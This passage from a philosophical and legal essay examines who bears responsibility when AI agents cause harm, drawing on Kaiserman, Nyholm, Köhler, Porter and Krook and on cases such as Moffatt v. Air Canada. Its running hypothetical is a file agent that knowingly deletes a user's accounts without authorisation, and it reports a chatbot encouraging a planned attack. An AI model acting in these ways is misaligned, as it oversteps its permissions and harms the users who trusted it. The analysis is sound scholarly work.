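In the second case, B's bullet does nothing to weaken the connection between A's bullet and the death. Responsibility isn't a fixed amount to be shared out, or A would halve his guilt by happening to fire at the same moment as a stranger. In the third case, Kaiserman thinks A is less responsible for the death, since his shot wasn't enough to cause it. Zimmerman disagrees. But even on Kaiserman's view, A is less responsible because his bullet did less, and he would be no more responsible if the second bullet had come from a gun that went off by itself. A may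 also deserve as much blame as if his shot had been enough, because he thought it would be.

The figures in the last column come from a formula by the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern:

$$\text{degree of responsibility} = \frac{1}{N+1}$$

Here $N$ is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on what this person did. If a committee passes a motion by 5 votes to 4, each of the five has a degree of responsibility of 1. If it passes by 9 to 0, four other members would have to switch sides before one vote could decide the outcome, so each member's degree is 1/5. Chockler and Halpern say the figure is lower because responsibility is more diffuse in the unanimous vote. But the formula also gives a degree of 1 to each of the 100 people who win a vote by 100 to 99, where responsibility seems at least as diffuse.

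The formula measures how close each voter came to deciding the result, which is a poor measure of blame. If nine directors all vote to poison a river, the formula assigns each a fifth of the responsibility, but none of them can accept only a fifth of the blame. Similarly, the file agent's guilt would not reduce the developer's. The developer would still have known the deletion rate, what lowering it would take, and how easy it would have been to let users restore their files.

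Compensation, unlike blame, is a fixed sum to be divided, which may be why the pie seems natural. If the accounts cost $10,000 to rebuild, the bookkeeper is owed $10,000 however many parties are to blame, and every dollar the deployer pays reduces what the developer has to pay. If a court assigned half the fault to the agent, which owns nothing, and made each party pay only its own share, the bookkeeper would be $5,000 short.

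Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, also denies that sharing responsibility means having less of it. She draws on the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who thought that everyone shares a responsibility for finding and discussing the problems that new technology creates, in addition to responsibility for their own acts. She also cites Iris Marion Young's account of how people in large organisations excuse themselves by saying that they didn't know, that they were working for someone else, or that they had no power to change anything. If an AI system could bear blame, these people could also excuse themselves by blaming the system.

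### A free act in between

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré described a principle that seems to lighten the developer's responsibility. If a second person freely and deliberately causes a harm, knowing what they are doing, we normally don't trace it back to whoever created the circumstances for it. A man plants a bomb outside his enemy's house and lights the fuse, which fizzles out. A passing stranger who also hates the victim relights it, and the victim dies. The bomber seems less responsible for the death than if the fuse had never gone out. By the same reasoning, the developer would be less responsible for anything its agent freely chose to do.

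Kaiserman tests this by replacing the stranger with a bolt of lightning that relights the fuse. The bomber again seems less responsible, although lightning can't take any of the blame. Kaiserman thinks this is because lighting the fuse wasn't enough to kill the victim in the circumstances we regard as normal. Zimmerman suggests instead that other people's acts are often hard to foresee and control. Both explanations apply as well to lightning as to people, so neither implies that free acts have a special power to relieve others of responsibility.

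The bomber also did nothing to cause the stranger's hatred, whereas the file agent's impatience came from the developer's training. When the agent loses patience with a user's ambiguous request, nothing unusual has intervened, so the case is more like a fuse burning normally. It would be more like the stranger's case if a rival of the bookkeeper had used a trick that nobody had thought of to talk the agent into destroying her accounts.

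Hart and Honoré also allowed exceptions. Someone who persuades, pays or orders another person to do harm remains responsible, because the second person acts on the first one's prompting. Someone who had a duty to guard against the harmful act may also remain responsible. In *Stansbie v Troman*, an English case from 1948, a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief walked in and stole jewellery. The thief acted freely, but the court held the decorator liable because his duty to the householder included taking care to keep thieves out.

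The file agent's developer trained it to ask before deleting, so the developer didn't prompt the deletion. The developer is more like the decorator, because users trusted it with their files, unauthorised deletion was the main risk it had to guard against, and it expected about 2,000 such deletions a year. A company that trained a billing agent to slip unwanted extras into customers' orders would be like the person who prompts, and the agent's free decision to add them would not excuse the company.

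However, foresight alone can't explain why the developer remains responsible. A shop that sells 100,000 kitchen knives can expect that somebody will eventually stab someone with one, but we don't blame the shop. It had no part in forming its customers' characters, it can't test them, and it would insult nearly all of them by treating them as suspects. The developer, by contrast, formed the agent's character, tested it, and could have made its deletions reversible.

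Sometimes the developer has a good excuse. Suppose the agent had passed every test that a careful developer could devise, and then decided to ruin the bookkeeper for reasons it had kept to itself. We would hardly blame the developer, but we would be just as lenient if the cause were an equally undetectable flaw in a program with no mind, so the excuse comes from what the developer couldn't have known.

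In one kind of case, responsibility does seem to transfer. A wants V dead, so she sends a runaway trolley towards ten people, knowing that B will divert it onto a track where it will kill only V. Kaiserman thinks B is as responsible for V's death as if the trolley had run away by accident, though B may deserve praise for saving ten lives. If A instead hypnotises B into pulling the lever, B isn't responsible, because his reasons play no part. In some cases between these two, B has a reason to pull the lever but wouldn't act on it without a little hypnosis. The more the hypnosis contributes, the less responsible B is and the more A's act contributes to the death.

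One becomes more responsible as the other becomes less so, but no responsibility is transferred between them. B becomes less responsible because he responds less to reasons, and a blow to the head could have the same effect. So if training made the file agent delete files regardless of its reasons, the agent would have an excuse and the developer would have done more of the damage. If the agent could weigh its reasons well and deleted the accounts anyway, it could be fully to blame, and so could a developer that had carelessly released it.

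### Parents and officers

Sparrow compared blaming programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. He is right that the parents of a thirty-year-old burglar are usually blameless, but they would share the blame if they had taught him to pick locks and sent him out with a list of addresses. Ordinary parents escape blame because their influence was weak and mixed with many others, they couldn't have predicted the burglary, and they can no longer do much about him. The developer, by contrast, measured its agent's behaviour before releasing it and can retrain or withdraw every copy.

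The limits on parents' control do depend on the child's being an agent. An adult has a right to run his own life, so his parents mustn't lock him in the house even to stop him from committing a burglary. If an AI system ever had a similar right, its developer might have to stop rewriting its values, and nobody could then fairly blame the developer for not rewriting them. This is probably the best argument that agency in the system would lighten the developer's responsibility. It applies only to the period after the developer has given up control, because the developer still chose to create the system and give it access to people's files. A company also couldn't use this argument while it was still retraining the system every month and selling its work.

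Military officers are a closer comparison, since they train people and then send them out under orders. Suppose an officer knows that soldiers trained in his unit loot a house on about one patrol in a thousand, and that sending a sergeant along would nearly always prevent it. He sends no sergeant, and one patrol loots a house. The soldiers are fully to blame for stealing. The officer is to blame for a different failing, leaving the householder unprotected, so there is no reason why blaming one more should mean blaming the other less.

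International criminal law treats legal guilt similarly. Under the Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, a military commander can be guilty of crimes committed by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The soldiers can be guilty too, and obeying orders is rarely a defence.

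A developer has more control over its agent's character than an officer has over his recruits', and better evidence of what the agent will do. Recruits arrive with eighteen years or more of other people's influence, and the officer can't rehearse a patrol 100,000 times to see what they will do. If the soldiers' freedom doesn't excuse the officer, it is hard to see why the agent's freedom would excuse the developer.

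### Supervised agency

Present systems may be agents of a more modest kind. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, distinguishes several levels of agency. A robot that finds objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket has the most basic kind, because it pursues a goal while responding to its surroundings. A more advanced agent also follows rules about how it may pursue its goals. A supervised agent does so under an authority that can stop it or take over. A responsible agent can understand criticism and respond by changing or defending what it does.

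Nyholm thinks self-driving cars and military robots are at most supervised agents, and that we should see what they do as a collaboration with the people in charge. He compares the machines to a child who robs a bank with an adult. The child carries the gun and does most of the work, but the adult is responsible because the robbery was his idea, and he watches and would step in if necessary. To find who is responsible for what a car does, Nyholm would ask who can start or stop it, whose preferences its driving follows, who is best placed to observe it, and who understands roughly how it works.

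These questions can have different answers. The bookkeeper started the file agent and could have stopped it if she had been watching. The developer understood it better, set how often it asks, and could observe its behaviour across millions of requests. A deletion takes a fraction of a second, so her power to stop the agent mattered much less than the developer's power to change it before the next request.

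Nyholm also points out that someone who chooses to use a device they know is dangerous can be responsible for the harm it does, even if it runs on a randomising algorithm. On his view, a machine threatens human responsibility only if it is an independent agent in some substantial sense. This leaves open what would happen to human responsibility if a system became such an agent.

Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, accepts that present systems are supervised agents but denies that they collaborate with anyone. Two people who walk side by side by coincidence aren't taking a walk together. On Michael Bratman's account of the difference, which Köhler thinks suits Nyholm best, people act together only if:

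1. each of them intends that they do it;
2. each intends to do it because of both intentions, and by way of plans that fit together;
3. all of this is common knowledge between them.

A passenger in a self-driving car only has to intend to use the car to get home, and the car only has to aim to reach an address. Neither has to intend that they drive home together, so the first condition is not met. Nyholm might answer that he meant a group with someone in command, but Köhler replies that even such a group needs a shared intention or plan.

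Köhler thinks we should see these AI systems as instruments, as we see working animals. Someone who sells a guard dog must train it well enough for the job, make sure its owner can control it, and warn the owner about the risks. The owner mustn't use it where it is likely to bite bystanders. Developers and users of AI systems have similar duties, and Köhler thinks theirs are stricter because they have more control than dog trainers do. If everybody fulfilled these duties and the risk was low enough, he would call any harm an accident.

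Köhler also imagines someone pursuing a goal with either a dog or an indeterministic machine, each with a 5% chance of hurting a bystander. He sees no moral difference between the two, and this seems right. The dog has goals and the machine has none, but the bystander faces the same danger either way, and the person has the same reasons not to create that danger.

Köhler's argument succeeds for cars, but it is less clear that it would succeed for an AI agent that writes out a plan for clearing a disk, lets the user strike out two of the steps, and changes the others to fit. That looks more like the meshing of plans that Bratman describes, although Keshet would deny that the agent intends anything. For now, the answer makes little difference to the developer's responsibility, since Nyholm and Köhler both hold the humans responsible. It would matter more for a system that could be blamed, because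 a collaborator, unlike an instrument, can share the blame for a joint project. Köhler limits his argument to agents that can't be responsible, so he isn't committed to treating such a system as an instrument.

### Principals and proxies

In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) gives an account of responsibility that would still apply if the system became a responsible agent. She thinks people who use autonomous systems delegate to them. In delegation, a principal starts a task and authorises a proxy to do it in the principal's place. Porter argues that the results are then as attributable to the principal as if the principal had acted personally, even if the principal could neither control nor foresee what the proxy did.

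She calls this a tracing principle, and compares it to tracing an accident back to a driver's decision to drink and drive. The driver can't use her lack of control as an excuse, because she chose to give it up. A delegated task can have several principals. In Porter's main example, a self-driving car fails to spot a child in dappled sunlight and injures him. Jacinta, the owner, had handed the driving over to the car, regulators had approved it for the road, and engineers had set the limits on how it would behave. Porter attributes the injury to all of them.

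"Attributable" here means only that each of them is open to moral appraisal and has to justify what they did. This resembles the answerability without fault that Kiener defends. Whether a principal is also to blame depends on her decision to delegate. Porter would blame principals who were negligent, whose purpose wasn't good enough to justify the risk, or who ignored moral aspects of the risk, such as whether the people exposed to it also benefit.

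The last condition is very strict. Porter says that Jacinta would be somewhat to blame for the child's injury if she had gone out only to show off her new car. But if the car is safer than Jacinta's own driving, she would have put the child in more danger by driving herself on an equally pointless trip. Few people would blame a careful driver for an unavoidable accident because her journey was frivolous. Porter also thinks regulators would be to blame if they approved the cars to demonstrate their country's technical skill. That motive may be discreditable, but if the cars save lives, approving them may still have been right.

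The first half of her account is more convincing. It treats the bookkeeper as a principal too, because she started the task and let the agent take her place. This helps explain why she may have to answer to her clients.

Porter next asks when a human proxy shares responsibility with a principal, using a case debated by Frances Kamm and Jeff McMahan. A lawyer evicts a poor tenant for a landlord, knowing that the tenant will become homeless. Kamm holds that the landlord is wholly responsible for what follows. McMahan answers that the lawyer could have resigned, and that the landlord can't pass on to her a permission to do wrong that he doesn't have. Porter agrees with McMahan and concludes that a proxy shares responsibility when it freely does something it knows to be wrong or deliberately goes beyond its instructions.

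The impatient file agent did both. On Porter's view it would be responsible, but its principals would be responsible too, as long as it was acting as their proxy. She thinks no present system qualifies, and that a future one might bear some marginal responsibility. Her principle fits the bookkeeper and the agent better than it fits a developer whose agent does something unrelated to its task. A landlord isn't answerable for everything his lawyer does. If the file agent used its access to attack a hospital, it would be better to ask whether the developer should have prevented the attack than to say the agent acted on the developer's behalf.

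### Civil liability

The law has to decide who pays compensation, which is a separate question from who deserves blame. A company can owe compensation even if it did nothing wrong, and some bad behavior creates no legal duty to pay.

A California law known as AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from claiming as a defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The bookkeeper would still have to prove the rest of her case, and the developer could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that its conduct didn't cause the loss, or that another person or company was at fault. The law doesn't address whether an AI system could ever deserve blame.

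The European Union has concentrated on defective products. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Someone who suffers harm must show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale, and the directive's preamble states that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. The maker of Matthias's elevator would therefore gain little by arguing that the elevator had learned its behaviour on its own.

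The directive also prevents a system's independence from reducing what a victim receives. If two companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the whole amount from either. But the bookkeeper may get nothing, because the directive covers lost data only if the data aren't used for professional purposes. A neighbour whose family photographs the agent deleted would have a better claim, though nobody would think the developer had wronged only the neighbour.

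A second European proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue people who were at fault in developing or using AI. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that the defendant's fault had led to the system's output. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025, so claims based on fault depend mainly on each country's own law.

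In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada tried something close to the excuse that AB 316 rules out. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on the airline's website told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to pay. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

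The decision supports the view, which Löhr accepts for simple transactions, that a chatbot speaks for the company behind it. But the decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned the company that deployed the chatbot. The question of the developer's liability never arose.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the developer of the chatbot app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its chatbots, died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to go ahead, including that the app was a defective product. The judge also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the company was liable. A settlement isn't an admission of fault, and the company's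 moral responsibility remains open to argument.

### A possible gap in criminal law

Criminal law usually requires a guilty mind as well as a harmful act, which makes it harder to apply to AI systems than the law of compensation. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, argues that AI agents could soon organise crimes for which it is unclear whether anyone is criminally responsible. An agent with a credit card can already hire people for small jobs through online platforms. Suppose a user tells an agent to recover a debt, intending it to act lawfully. The agent pays one person to copy a key and another to collect a box from a flat, and neither knows they are helping with a theft. The user didn't intend a theft either, and the agent has no mind that the law recognises.

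If a human had planned this, the law would convict the planner and treat the helpers as innocent. Krook illustrates the difference with the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot in 2021 that he meant to kill the Queen. The chatbot called this "very wise" and said he could do it. Police later arrested him with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence. Krook thinks a person who had said the same things would probably have been guilty of encouraging the crime, since English courts require very little encouragement. But they also require an intention to encourage, which the law doesn't attribute to software.

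To close the gap, he proposes making users and hired helpers criminally liable for risks that are common knowledge, even without intent. He would also create offences for people who deliberately bypass an AI system's safeguards. Developers would face strict liability offences for harm to the public and for systemic risks. He also considers prosecuting the agents themselves but finds this impractical.

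This is a gap in a narrower sense than Matthias's. A developer that knew its agent sometimes hired people to steal, and released it anyway, would be morally to blame even if no existing offence covered its conduct. Offences based on recklessness would apply to such a developer without punishing people who had done nothing wrong. Strict liability is harder to defend for the person who collected the box. Unless something about the job should have made her suspicious, convicting her would close the legal gap by punishing someone who wasn't to blame.
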